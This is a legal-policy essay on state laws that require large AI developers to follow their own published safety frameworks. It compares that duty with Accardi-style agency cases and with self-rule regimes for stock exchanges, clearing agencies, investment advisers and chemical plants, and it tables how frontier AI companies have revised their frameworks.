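In October 1973 President Richard Nixon ordered his Attorney General to fire Archibald Cox, the Watergate Special Prosecutor, who had refused to drop a subpoena for the White House tapes. The Attorney General resigned instead, and Robert Bork, as Acting Attorney General, fired Cox. A Justice Department regulation allowed his dismissal only for extraordinary improprieties, and nobody had accused Cox of any. Bork revoked the regulation a few days after the dismissal.

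In *Nader v. Bork* (1973), the federal district court in Washington, D.C. ruled the dismissal illegal because the regulation was still in force when Bork fired Cox. The judge also refused to give effect to the revocation. The department had issued a nearly identical regulation within weeks, so he concluded that it had revoked the old one only to get rid of Cox.

The new regulation protected Cox's successor, Leon Jaworski, and became important in the Supreme Court case *United States v. Nixon* (1974). In April 1974 Jaworski obtained a subpoena for recordings of specific White House conversations to use in the criminal trial of seven Nixon aides and supporters. Nixon published edited transcripts of 43 conversations and asked the trial court to cancel the subpoena. He argued, among other things, that judges had no authority to settle a dispute between two members of the executive branch.

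Chief Justice Burger answered this by pointing to the regulation, in which the Attorney General had given the Special Prosecutor explicit power to contest a president's claim that documents were privileged. It also barred removing the Special Prosecutor without the "consensus" of eight leaders of Congress. Burger cited *Accardi* and wrote, "So long as this regulation is extant it has the force of law." The Attorney General could in theory have amended or revoked it, but he had not, so it still bound the executive branch. All eight justices who took part agreed, and Nixon had to hand over the recordings.

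The Attorney General could probably have revoked the regulation quickly, because it concerned the department's own organisation and staff, and rules of that kind are exempt from notice and comment. The most likely reason it survived is political. Cox's dismissal had caused a public outcry, and revoking his successor's protection in the middle of the dispute would have looked like a second attempt to stop the investigation. The justices did not discuss this, but the case suggests that publicity can preserve a rule that is legally easy to change.

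### What repeal costs an agency

Most legislative rules have stronger legal protection than the one in *Nixon*, because an agency usually has to go through notice and comment again to repeal them. Mastrodimos estimates that agencies generally take one to two years to finish a significant rulemaking after publishing the proposal. The analysis required for a major rule can cost millions of dollars. A repeal also competes with the agency leaders' other priorities.

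The agency must then be able to defend its reasons. Magill points out that this is much harder than what a legislature must do, since an economic law usually needs only a minimal justification. An agency's explanation must rest on the evidence it had when it decided, and its lawyers cannot add better reasons after someone sues.

Changing a rule can take more than a year. On the last full day of the first Trump administration, the Department of Health and Human Services published a rule under which its old regulations would expire automatically unless it reviewed them by certain deadlines. The Biden administration disliked the rule but could not ignore it. According to Mastrodimos, the administration postponed the rule's effective date and published the repeal in May 2022, about sixteen months after the rule was published.

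Sometimes an agency runs out of time to repeal a rule and has to obey it. In 2001 the Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) set itself a 2004 deadline for issuing a rule on toxic pollution from vehicles. By 2004 the agency had different leaders, and it missed the deadline. The Sierra Club, an environmental group, sued, and a court held that the agency had to issue the rule. The EPA finished it in 2007. If the later leaders objected to the 2001 promise, they should have started repealing it well before the deadline.

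An agency that issued guidance instead avoids most of these burdens, though it may still have to explain a sudden change of policy. How hard a self-authored rule is to change therefore depends largely on the form its author chose.

### Thirty days before and thirty days after

A developer's framework is closer to guidance in this respect. California requires a large developer to review its framework at least once a year and update it "as appropriate". A developer that makes a material modification has 30 days afterwards to publish the new version and a justification, whereas an agency normally has to publish a legislative rule at least 30 days before it takes effect.

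New York also requires a developer to republish its framework with a justification after a material change, according to the law firm Davis Polk.

California's law does not require the justification to be good. The justification cannot be materially false or misleading, because the law bans such statements about how a developer manages catastrophic risk. But a developer could truthfully justify dropping an evaluation by saying that its competitors do not run it. A court reviewing an agency would ask whether that reason was adequate given the evidence, but the California statute does not direct judges to do the same.

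The statute does not define "material" either. Dropping an evaluation for biological weapons surely qualifies, while correcting a spelling mistake does not. Changing "will complete" to "will normally complete" should also qualify, though a company might dispute it, because the extra word would let the company set aside a firm commitment whenever it thought circumstances were unusual.

### A three-date example

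Suppose the company in the five-of-six example plans ahead. Its published framework promises six evaluations before every release, and the sixth is three weeks away.

| Day | What the company does | What California law requires |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | Amends its framework to promise only five evaluations | No advance notice or approval, but the 30 days begin |
| 1 | Releases the model | A transparency report no later than the release, with no materially misleading statements |
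| 30 | Publishes the amended framework and a justification | Publication by this day |

The company has met the deadline for publishing its amendment, so the state would have to find a violation on day 1.

The transparency report is the company's biggest problem, because it must summarise what the company did to fulfil its framework. On day 1, the framework on the company's website still requires six evaluations. If the report says the company followed its framework without mentioning the amendment, most readers will think it completed all six, so the claim is probably a misleading statement about compliance. The good-faith exception would not help executives who knew the public version was out of date.

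The company could avoid this by disclosing the amendment in the report. It would then gain little by waiting until day 30 to publish the new text, since the public would already know it had dropped an evaluation just before a release.

Whether the company also broke the compliance duty depends on which document counted as its framework on day 1. The state would argue that it was the published one. The California Legislature told developers, in one sentence about one document, to write, implement, comply with and publish a framework. A text the company has shown to nobody is hard to describe as the framework it publishes. The law's purpose also supports the state, because outsiders cannot hold a company to promises that it can secretly replace.

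*Ruiz* supports the state's case by analogy. The Supreme Court did not let the Bureau of Indian Affairs rely on a condition it had never properly published. A developer that relies on an unpublished amendment is similarly using a private rule to excuse itself from a public one.

The developer has a good textual reply. Under the statute, a developer that "makes" a modification must publish "the modified" framework within 30 days, so the modification apparently exists before anyone outside the company sees it. The same section requires the transparency report "before, or concurrently with" a release, so the legislature knew how to require publication in advance but did not do so for amendments.

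The statute's wording seems to slightly favor the developer's reading, and a judge may hesitate to impose a penalty when the statute is unclear. An unpublished amendment can therefore probably count as the framework for up to 30 days. This is a poor result, at least for amendments that weaken a promise, and the legislature could fix it by making such amendments take effect only on publication. A company that adds an evaluation does not need a grace period, because it can run the new evaluation immediately without breaking the old framework.

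New York may be able to address the problem without a new statute. Its new office has rulemaking power, according to the law firm Wiley's *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models* (2026), and could try to use it to make developers submit amendments before relying on them. A developer might object that this goes beyond what the statute allows.

### Amendments that should not count

Even on the developer's reading, the company must have amended its framework by day 1. It cannot release the model after five evaluations and later call that decision an amendment. If it could, any breach would count as an amendment, and the duty to comply would mean nothing. The statute requires a written framework, so an amendment should also be in writing, and someone with authority should have approved it before the release.

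Proving the date of the amendment could be difficult because the company does not have to tell the state anything on day 0. If a journalist discovers the missing evaluation on day 10, the company might write the amendment that evening and date it to the previous week. This worry is realistic, since Vitarelli's department backdated his second dismissal notice by more than two years. The Attorney General would need emails, meeting records or a witness to show when the amendment was written.

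A company might also amend its framework for a single release and restore the promise a few weeks later. It would still have to publish the temporary version, because the California statute covers material modifications and has no exception for those later reversed. The state could cite *Nader v. Bork* to argue that the temporary amendment had no effect. But the judge in that case relied on the principle that an agency may not revoke a regulation arbitrarily, and the statute imposes no such limit on developers.

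The framework itself may provide a better safeguard. California requires each framework to describe how the developer revisits and updates it, including any criteria that trigger an update. If a framework requires the safety committee to approve every amendment, a chief executive who amends it alone has broken the framework, because the duty to comply covers the amendment procedure as well as the evaluations.

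A developer could use this to make its promises harder to withdraw. It could state that no amendment will apply to a model that has already finished training, or that weaker terms take effect only 60 days after publication. Magill describes agencies doing something similar when they require several officials to agree before a policy can change. The developer could later amend the amendment procedure, but only by following the existing procedure.

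### Fewer and weaker promises

If changing a rule is easy, a body that expects courts to enforce its rules strictly may write weaker ones. Stevens gave this reason in *Caceres* for not excluding the tax investigators' recordings. The executive branch could decide whether to have a rule on recordings and what it required. If judges threw out evidence after every breach, the executive might adopt "fewer and less protective regulations". He thought good rules that officials occasionally broke were better than no rules, or rules that only expressed a wish.

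Stevens offered this as a possibility and cited no agency that had reacted this way. He even said he was not suggesting that the tax service would abandon its own rules. It would have had trouble doing so, because it had written them to comply with the Attorney General's instruction to every department. The warning is more plausible for a body that answers to nobody else for the content of its rules.

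Metzger and Stack also worry that lawsuits lead agencies to write vaguer instructions to their staff. They point out that officials, who still need to know what to do, develop unwritten understandings of what a vague instruction really means. The public can read only the instruction, and different offices may apply different understandings of it.

The evidence that agencies behave this way is limited, as Metzger and Stack acknowledge. Some studies have found that agencies do not generally switch from legislative rules to guidance to avoid notice and comment. But those studies looked at rules for outsiders, and an agency that wants to bind companies nationwide has good reasons to use a legislative rule anyway. Disclaimers like the one that helped defeat Wilkinson's claim are better evidence. Agencies have added them to their guidance since the early 1990s, evidently to avoid giving outsiders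 grounds to sue.

### Why agencies bind themselves anyway

Agencies still write rules that courts can enforce against them, partly because enforceability makes their promises more believable. Magill points out that an agency can make a promise enforceable by putting it in a legislative rule. An agency that does not want to be bound can usually issue guidance instead, although a court might treat the guidance as binding anyway.

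A binding rule can also protect an agency from pressure. Suppose an influential member of Congress wants a licence for a friend who does not meet the published criteria. The agency's head can reply that the law requires the agency to follow its rule. The member would then have to persuade the agency to change the rule for everyone, which is slower and far more visible than making one exception.

Mastrodimos compares an agency that sets itself a binding deadline to an army that lights a fire behind itself to convince its enemy that it cannot retreat. In 2020 the EPA told coal plants to apply by November 30 if they wanted to keep using certain waste ponds, and promised to decide each application within 60 days. Environmental groups could sue if it missed that deadline, so a plant's owner had reason to expect a real decision and to prepare for a refusal.

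Mastrodimos also argues that enforcement gives an agency more choice. If courts enforce the deadlines in legislative rules, an agency can make a firm promise in a rule or a flexible one in guidance, whereas it could make only weak promises if courts enforced no deadlines. The disadvantage is that an agency's former leaders can bind the successors voters have since chosen.

An agency is therefore most likely to accept enforcement when it wants outsiders to believe it, and to avoid enforcement when it only wants to manage its own staff.

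### Does the argument carry over to AI developers?

A large developer has some of the same reasons to bind itself. Its safety staff may want a rule to cite when the sales department asks for an earlier release. Business customers may prefer a supplier whose promises the state can enforce. A company that fears a race to release unsafe models might also gain if its competitors' promises became enforceable when its own did.

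But a developer gets less from a binding promise than an agency does. The EPA's promise to issue a vehicle rule was credible because the agency would have needed a long public process to withdraw it. A developer that can amend its framework the day before a release has committed itself to very little. Competitors and customers who understand this will trust the promise less, while the developer still risks a penalty if it forgets to amend the framework before it acts.

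This makes Stevens's warning somewhat more persuasive for developers than for agencies. But easy amendment also gives a company less reason to make vague promises. It may be more willing to promise six named evaluations if it knows it can change the list when one becomes obsolete. If every amendment needed a year of public procedure, a careful lawyer would probably advise the company not to name any evaluations.

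A sensible compromise would let developers strengthen their frameworks immediately but require them to publish weaker terms some time before relying on them. A month would be long enough for outsiders to notice and object. The notice period would also stop a company from dropping an evaluation because it was about to delay a release.

### How three companies have changed their frameworks

Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind have all revised their frameworks since the start of 2025. Some of the main changes weakened their promises, and others added to them.

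| Company and date | Change | Effect |
|---|---|---|
| Google DeepMind, February 2025 | Stated that its use of the framework's protocols may depend on whether other developers adopt similar ones | Conditional on competitors |
| OpenAI, April 2025 | Removed persuasion from the dangerous capabilities that the framework tracks | Dropped |
| OpenAI, April 2025 | Allowed itself to adjust its requirements if a rival releases a high-risk system without comparable safeguards | Conditional on competitors |
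| Anthropic, May 2025 | Narrowed the kinds of insider theft that one of its security standards has to withstand | Softened |
| Google DeepMind, September 2025 | Added harmful manipulation as a danger, and extended safety reviews to some large internal uses of its models | Added |
| Anthropic, February 2026 | Gave up much of its promise to hold back models on its own until safeguards were ready, and introduced public safety goals and regular risk reports | Dropped and added |

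The companies gave reasons for most of these changes. OpenAI said it would deal with persuasion through its other policies. It also promised to confirm that the risks had changed before relaxing a requirement because of a rival, and to announce the adjustment publicly. Google DeepMind argued that some safeguards do little for society unless the whole industry uses them. Anthropic similarly argued in 2026 that if a careful company stops while others continue, the least careful developers may set the pace.

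That argument has some force, because a company that stops alone may lose its influence over the industry without making anybody safer. But a promise that depends on what competitors do is much harder to enforce, because the state has to investigate the competitors before it can decide whether the company broke the promise. Nearly every developer can also find a rival that does less in some respect.

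Anthropic's change in May 2025 resembles the three-date example. The company narrowed its security standard about a week before it released Claude Opus 4, the first model it applied that standard to. It published the change first, so outsiders could criticise it before the release. The timing does not prove that Anthropic narrowed the standard because it could not meet the original, but it is a good reason to require more time between an amendment and a release.

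### Why the revisions do not prove that the law backfired

Most of the changes in the table came too early to confirm Stevens's warning. California's governor signed SB 53 on September 29, 2025, and the compliance duty began in January 2026. Companies may have expected some regulation before then, but they had other reasons to revise their frameworks. Competition had increased, their models were approaching the thresholds they had set, and they had learned which of their early commitments were impractical.

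Anthropic's February 2026 revision came after the duty began, but its stated reason was competition, and a company might well have made the same change without any law. The later revisions, including the rewrite that OpenAI began in August, are also hard to attribute to the duty, because a fast-moving field would probably have produced frequent revisions anyway.

It also matters which document a company changes. In December 2025 Anthropic published a separate compliance framework for California's law and kept its older policy as a voluntary one. A change to the voluntary policy may therefore not count as changing the framework the statute covers. This arrangement could be harmless, since a company may reasonably want one document for regulators and another for its broader ambitions. But it also lets a company keep its boldest promises in the document the state cannot enforce, which is close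 to what Stevens feared.

Researchers could get better evidence by comparing promises that the law covers with promises that it does not. Developers publish policies on child safety, political misuse and other matters that mostly fall outside the compliance duty. If a company changed "will" to "aim to" throughout its framework in 2026 but left those other policies alone, the law would be a likely cause. Researchers could also compare large developers with those whose revenue is below $500 million, but smaller developers differ in many other ways, so the results would only be suggestive.

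### What keeps the promises from shrinking

California's list of required subjects sets the minimum a framework must discuss. A developer cannot avoid enforcement by deleting its chapter on securing model weights, because the framework would then be incomplete, but it can replace a detailed commitment in that chapter with a weak one. The list therefore guards better against the "fewer" rules Stevens warned of than against the "less protective" ones.

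The published justification does more to discourage weak promises. A company that drops an evaluation has to explain why, and critics can compare the explanation with what the company said when it introduced the evaluation. Employees will read the explanation too, and some may know whether it is true. A company could still satisfy the rule with a paragraph about aligning with industry practice. The New York office might reduce this problem by requiring companies to list every weakened commitment and give a separate reason for each.

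Illinois's audits will help establish which version of the framework applied on a given day, since the auditor can ask for the records behind an amendment. That should make backdating riskier. But the auditor checks whether the company complied with its framework, so if the company properly amended it to promise five evaluations, completing five is full compliance. The auditor has no duty to report that the old version was safer.

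Reputational damage is the only one of these checks that can penalize a company for lawfully weakening its rules, and its effect varies a good deal. Customers who want the most capable model may not care about a change to a security standard, and frequent revisions are hard for anyone to track. A company has more to lose if its staff or investors chose it because of its safety promises.

The Attorney General in *Nixon* probably did not change the Special Prosecutor's regulation because the country was watching. Few amendments to a safety framework will attract as much attention. They are most likely to do so if the public sees them before a release, while the company can still change its mind, but California's 30-day rule allows the company to publish them after the release.

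## Private organisations already required by law to follow their own rules

Federal law required some organisations to follow their own rules before California required AI developers to comply with their own frameworks. Congress requires stock exchanges to comply with their own rules, and regulators require investment advisers and chemical plants to write internal procedures and carry them out. Most of these organisations are private businesses, without the presidentially appointed board that helped make the Legal Services Corporation part of the government in Wilkinson's case. Their duty comes from a statute or regulation, not the Accardi doctrine, so their experience is a closer guide to the AI laws than the agency cases are.

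### Stock exchanges

The New York Stock Exchange (NYSE) is a limited liability company owned by a larger business, Intercontinental Exchange. It is also a self-regulatory organization, which means it makes rules for the firms that trade on it and disciplines those that break them. The Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), a federal agency, supervises it.

Section 19(g)(1) of the Securities Exchange Act of 1934 (*Registration, responsibilities, and oversight of self-regulatory organizations*) requires every self-regulatory organization, such as a stock exchange, to comply with the Act, the SEC's regulations and "its own rules". The same sentence requires exchanges to enforce the rules against their members "absent reasonable justification or excuse". An exchange may therefore be excused for failing to discipline a broker, but that sentence has no such exception for an exchange that breaks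 a rule itself. California's good-faith exception for developers' statements is similarly limited.

An exchange usually needs the SEC's permission to change a rule. It files the new text with an explanation, and the SEC publishes the proposal and invites comments. The SEC then has 45 days, or 90 if it extends the period, to approve the change, reject it or begin formal proceedings, which can last until 240 days after publication. If the SEC misses its deadline, the change counts as approved. Fee changes, interpretations of existing rules and purely administrative changes take effect as soon as the exchange files them, but the SEC can suspend them within 60 days. The SEC can also rewrite an exchange's rules.

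An exchange could not change a rule one day and rely on the change the next, as an AI developer could by dropping an evaluation the day before it releases a model. The SEC normally may not approve an ordinary rule change until 30 days after publishing the proposal, so customers and competitors would know about the change before the exchange could rely on it.

### Facebook's first day of trading

The SEC's case against Nasdaq concerned Facebook's initial public offering on May 18, 2012. Nasdaq planned to start trading with an auction that would match the buy and sell orders it had collected. According to the SEC (2013), a design flaw made the auction software fall 19 minutes behind the incoming orders. Nasdaq's senior managers held an emergency call, had a few lines of code removed and let trading begin without understanding the cause. The auction left out more than 38,000 orders, and about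 30,000 of those stayed in the system for over two hours.

This broke several of Nasdaq's rules, including its basic rule on the order in which it must execute trades. Nasdaq also ended up owing more than three million Facebook shares through an error account that its rules did not allow. It made about $10.8 million when it bought the shares to close that position.

The SEC found that Nasdaq had violated section 19(g)(1), even though its managers had expected their fix to work. Nasdaq agreed to pay $10 million without admitting or denying the findings. The penalty was the largest the SEC had ever imposed on an exchange, but it was less than Nasdaq's profit on the shares. InvestmentNews' *Nasdaq to pay $10 million to settle SEC Facebook case* (2013) put the losses from the offering at almost $500 million.

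Investors generally cannot enforce the duty themselves. Federal appeals courts have held that the Exchange Act gives investors no right to sue an exchange for breaking its own rules. Courts have also held that exchanges are immune from damages for their actions as regulators. The New York and Illinois AI laws also bar private suits, but they do not provide such immunity.

### Operating without a rule

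A year after the Nasdaq case, the SEC (2014) charged the NYSE and two affiliated exchanges over practices between 2008 and 2012. Some of these practices broke the exchanges' own rules. For instance, the NYSE sent its floor brokers information about closing orders earlier than its rules specified. Other practices required a rule that the exchanges did not have. The NYSE let customers place their computers close to its trading systems on terms that differed between customers, without any rule to make the terms fair.

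The exchanges and an affiliated broker paid $4.5 million. The exchanges also had to hire an independent consultant to review how they decided whether a practice needed a rule and whether they then followed it.

Exchanges can be charged with operating without a rule, which partly answers Justice Stevens's warning that strict enforcement could lead to fewer rules. An exchange gains little by having fewer rules, because it can break the law by continuing a practice that its rules don't cover. An AI developer can easily write a weak rule instead, but this is harder for an exchange because the SEC can reject the text.

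The 2014 order did not end the violations. Davies (2018), in *NYSE Fined $14 Million by SEC for Series of Rule Violations*, reported that the NYSE and its sister exchanges had again lacked some necessary rules and broken others. The new charges also covered mistakes in handling a three-and-a-half-hour trading halt in July 2015. The law firm Shearman quoted the SEC as saying that the breach of its earlier order had been "a significant factor" in setting the penalties. The second penalty was about three times the first, which had evidently not been enough to prevent further violations.

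### A safety fund that was too small

The best parallel to a skipped AI evaluation comes from the Options Clearing Corporation (OCC), which is also a self-regulatory organization. OCC guarantees trades in every stock option listed on a US exchange. Each member firm deposits money with OCC as security. If a firm fails and its deposit does not cover the losses, OCC can draw on a common fund.

In 2019, with the SEC's approval, OCC adopted a rule that required it to include the cost of closing out a failed firm's positions in both the firms' deposits and the stress tests that determined the fund's size. It applied the rule to deposits in October 2019 but not to the stress tests until June 2021. At times the fund was nearly $600 million too small, according to the SEC's *In the Matter of The Options Clearing Corporation* (2023).

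According to the order, one team was working on the deposits and another on the stress tests, and neither planned for the connection between them. Employees pointed out the gap several times in 2018. Their reminders ended up in a category called "Business As Usual", and the deposits team closed its project without reading them. The staff who checked OCC's models reviewed each one separately, and the internal auditors relied on those reviews.

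OCC paid $17 million to settle the case (SEC, 2023). The SEC blamed weak controls, human error and poor management, and did not need to prove that OCC had meant to break the rule. It treated the missing protection as the breach, whether or not a member firm failed while the fund was too small. This is useful for the five-of-six example because a safety framework also guards against an event that will probably not happen in any given month.

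The case is less encouraging about deterrence. On September 4, 2019, OCC agreed to pay $15 million over earlier failures in its risk management. The SEC counted the new rule in OCC's favour in that settlement, but OCC began breaking the rule the next month. The SEC must examine OCC at least once a year, but the breach lasted more than a year and a half.

### Investment advisers

Investment advisers have a looser duty. Rule 206(4)-7, *Compliance procedures and practices*, in the Code of Federal Regulations, requires a registered adviser to "adopt and implement" written policies "reasonably designed" to prevent violations of the law on advisers. The adviser must also review the policies every year and name a chief compliance officer to administer them.

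The SEC does not approve these policies. In *Compliance Programs of Investment Companies and Investment Advisers*, the release that introduced the rule, the SEC declined to prescribe their contents because advisers differ too much. California's legislature left developers similar freedom. However, the SEC listed ten issues it expected an adviser to cover if they were relevant to its business, including the protection of clients' assets and plans for keeping the business running in an emergency.

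A firm that lacks adequate policies breaks the rule even if no other violation follows. The SEC wanted to be able to act before clients suffered harm. In 2020, for example, it fined the investment firm Ares Management $1 million for failing to implement and enforce adequate policies against the misuse of inside information, though it did not accuse anybody of insider trading. An Ares employee sat on the board of a company whose shares Ares was buying, and compliance staff had not checked thoroughly enough whether the employee had inside information.

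Good faith alone is no defence, because the SEC does not have to prove intent. But the rule requires policies that are "reasonably designed", so an adviser that wrote a sensible policy and trained its staff does not necessarily break the rule when one employee makes a mistake. California requires a developer to "comply with" its own framework, which gives the developer less protection when such mistakes happen.

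According to its summary of public comments, the SEC also asked about requiring periodic compliance reviews by third parties, but its final rule requires only the adviser's own annual review. Illinois chose the stricter option for AI developers by requiring independent audits.

### Chemical plants

The Occupational Safety and Health Administration (OSHA) enforces the federal process safety management standard, which covers workplaces with large quantities of dangerous chemicals, such as 10,000 pounds of a flammable gas. The standard, as published in the Code of Federal Regulations (2020), requires employers to "develop and implement" written operating procedures with "clear instructions" for doing the work safely.

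The standard prescribes much of what the procedures must contain. They must cover each phase of operation, including startup and emergency shutdown, and explain the equipment's safe operating limits and the consequences of exceeding them. The employer must certify every year that the procedures are current and accurate. Before hazardous chemicals enter a new facility, a safety review must confirm that adequate procedures are in place, much as a safety committee is supposed to review an AI model before release.

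A court applied the requirement of clear instructions in a case from Albemarle's plant in Pasadena, Texas. In January 1993 an operator shut down a reactor by following his supervisor's handwritten notes, which left out a vital step for shutting off and draining water. The company's ten-page document covered that step in one line, an instruction to activate the system with no explanation of how. OSHA treated this as a violation of the standard.

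Albemarle argued that nobody had defined "clear" or "safely", and that the agency should judge it by common industry practice. Judge Barksdale, writing for the Fifth Circuit in 2000, rejected this argument because the company had no written instructions for the step. By analogy, a court could find that a single sentence about evaluations does not meet New York's requirement to describe an AI developer's practices "in detail".

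The violation counted as "serious" because a reactor explosion could have killed somebody, although no explosion had occurred. The statute makes an exception if the employer could not have known about the danger even with reasonable diligence. Under the statute, an employer's good faith can also reduce the penalty, but it does not excuse the breach. Albemarle's penalty for the inadequate instructions was $5,000.

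Barksdale also considered a separate rule on "safe work practices". The government argued that these had to be in writing, but he disagreed because the word "written" appeared in the rule on operating procedures and not in this one. A California court could use the same reasoning to limit the good-faith exception to statements.

### A company that ignored its own procedure

The Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) has a nearly identical rule on operating procedures, which led to a criminal case against TPC Group. According to the Justice Department's *United States of America v. TPC Group LLC* (2024), the company's plant in Port Neches, Texas, made butadiene, a flammable chemical used in synthetic rubber. In pipes with little or no flow, butadiene can form a solid called popcorn polymer, which keeps growing and can cause an explosion.

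TPC knew this, and its written procedure required staff to inject a chemical that stopped the growth, flush the pipe every month by running a pump, or do both. After TPC took one pump out of service, it did not follow the procedure for that pump's line. On November 27, 2019, the plant exploded, injuring five people and forcing everyone within four miles to evacuate.

The government charged that TPC "knowingly failed to implement its own written operating procedure", and the company pleaded guilty. Prosecutors therefore read "implement" to include following a procedure as well as setting it up. The crime was the knowing violation, so the government did not have to prove that the violation caused harm. If the company had mistakenly believed that staff were flushing the line, it might have had a defence to the criminal charge, but it could still have faced civil penalties.

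The explosion did affect the possible fine, because the maximum was $500,000 or twice the gain or loss from the offence. EPA's *TPC Group LLC Settlement Information Sheet* (2024) put the property damage at more than $580 million. TPC agreed to a criminal fine of $18 million, a civil penalty of $12.1 million and about $80 million of safety improvements. The AI laws do not raise their maximum penalties in proportion to the damage.

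The EPA concluded that the monthly flushing in TPC's own procedure would have prevented the explosion, so a company can have an adequate rule and still cause a disaster by not following it.

### The four regimes compared

| | Exchanges and clearing agencies | Investment advisers | Chemical plants | Large AI developers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Who approves the rules | The SEC, for most changes | Nobody outside the firm | Nobody outside the company | Nobody outside the company |
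| Minimum content | Rules must be consistent with the Exchange Act, and some practices need a rule | Policies must be reasonably designed, and the SEC expects ten issues where relevant | Clear instructions for each phase of operation, plus other listed contents | Ten subjects, but no required safeguards or danger thresholds |
| Who inspects | The SEC | The SEC | OSHA and the EPA | No regular government inspector, though Illinois will require outside audits |
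| Sanctions | Penalties, censure, limits on operations, removal of officers, and suspension or loss of registration | Penalties, censure, and suspension or loss of registration | Civil penalties, orders to fix hazards and, under the EPA's rule, criminal fines | Civil penalties |

The table shows two ways to stop an organisation from writing itself easy rules. The SEC reviews most new exchange rules before they take effect. Advisers and chemical plants can write and amend their procedures without permission, but the law sets a quality standard that a regulator can apply afterwards. Albemarle could not defend itself by saying it had followed its one-line instruction, because the instruction was inadequate. California's AI law has neither safeguard, and New York's requires detail, which is only a start.

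Inspection also seems important, because a breach can last for years if nobody looks. After the TPC explosion, the EPA investigated the company's other plant, in Houston, and found more than 2,000 violations, all of which it traced to the company's failure to carry out the safety systems it had developed. Both plants had been under the same legal duty before the explosion, but that alone was not enough to get the company to follow its procedures.

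The value of severe sanctions is harder to judge. The SEC can suspend an exchange or clearing agency for up to a year, but it settled with Nasdaq, the NYSE and OCC for payments and promises to improve. It could hardly have suspended OCC without stopping most trading in stock options. A regulator with the power to withdraw a widely used AI model might hesitate to use it for the same reason.

Penalties for chemical plants have sometimes been small. In September 2012 a boiler exploded while workers were starting it at a refinery in Wynnewood, Oklahoma, killing two of them. In *Secretary of Labor v. Wynnewood Refining Co., LLC* (2019), the Occupational Safety and Health Review Commission (OSHRC), which hears challenges to OSHA's citations, upheld twelve violations, for which the total penalty was $58,000. The violations included inadequate operating procedures and a failure to carry out written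 ones.

The refinery also avoided the higher penalties for repeat offenders because its earlier violations happened before a change of ownership. According to Justia's *Scalia v. Wynnewood Refining* (2020), the Commission treated the previous owner as a different employer. New York and Illinois also set higher maximum penalties for later violations, so a developer that has changed owners could make the same argument.

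OSHA has also had trouble getting larger penalties upheld. SAFTENG's *OSHRC differs on what constitutes RAGAGEP* reproduces a decision in a case where the government sought $2.87 million for 65 alleged violations of the process safety standard at a refinery inspected in 2009. A judge rejected all but five and set the penalty at $35,000.

### How good the evidence is

The cases are good evidence that a duty to follow one's own rules can be enforced in court. Regulators penalised organisations for breaking particular rules, without having to prove harm, and honest mistakes were not a general excuse. This should ease worries that California's compliance duty is too unusual to enforce.

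The enforcement orders are much weaker evidence that the duty makes organisations safer, because they describe the breaches that regulators found, not the accidents that careful companies avoided. Many are also settlements in which the company admitted nothing. A proper test would compare similar companies with and without the duty, or the same industry before and after it took effect, while allowing for other changes in technology and regulation. The repeated violations at the NYSE and OCC suggest that money penalties have limited effect, but both might have behaved worse without the penalties.

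The cases therefore don't show which feature matters most, but they give the most support to regular inspection combined with rules specific enough to check. The SEC could show exactly which calculation OCC had left out, and the government could name the pipe that TPC had not flushed. Prior approval probably helps prevent weak rules, but it did not stop OCC from forgetting to carry out an approved one.

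### The case against the comparison

These industries have had much longer than AI developers to learn which rules work well. Chemical engineers understand why popcorn polymer grows and how to stop it. Nobody can be nearly as confident that a particular evaluation would prevent an AI catastrophe, or that a model that passes it is safe. The SEC could also calculate OCC's shortfall in dollars.

These organisations have established regulators too. The SEC has supervised exchanges since the 1930s, and OSHA has inspectors who know refineries. A state Attorney General enforces many unrelated laws and has far fewer people who could judge an AI evaluation. Customers also help police exchanges. One of the problems in the SEC's 2018 order against the NYSE had already led a customer to complain, whereas the people an AI safety framework protects would rarely notice that an evaluation had been skipped.

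Slow review is a strong objection to copying the SEC's power of approval. Formal review of an exchange's rule can take eight months, and AI developers often revise their frameworks sooner than that, so they might have to keep running obsolete tests while they waited for permission to replace them. An official without much expertise might also approve a poor framework, which the company could then present to the public as safe.

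The objection is weaker against inspection, because an inspector can check whether a company completed the six evaluations it promised without knowing whether six is the right number. Requiring a company to publish weaker terms in advance does not depend on a mature science of AI safety either.

Enforcement also helped the process safety standard mature. When OSHA issued it in 1992, Albemarle could plausibly complain that nobody knew what "clear" instructions were. The Review Commission did not decide its first case under the standard until 1999. Since then the same general wording has covered businesses as different as oil refineries and a chicken processor, which lost an appeal over its written maintenance procedures, according to SAFTENG's *A chicken processor loses its appeal regarding MI procedures*. The AI laws will probably need a similar series of decisions before anyone knows what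 they require in practice, and these will come slowly if the states bring few cases.
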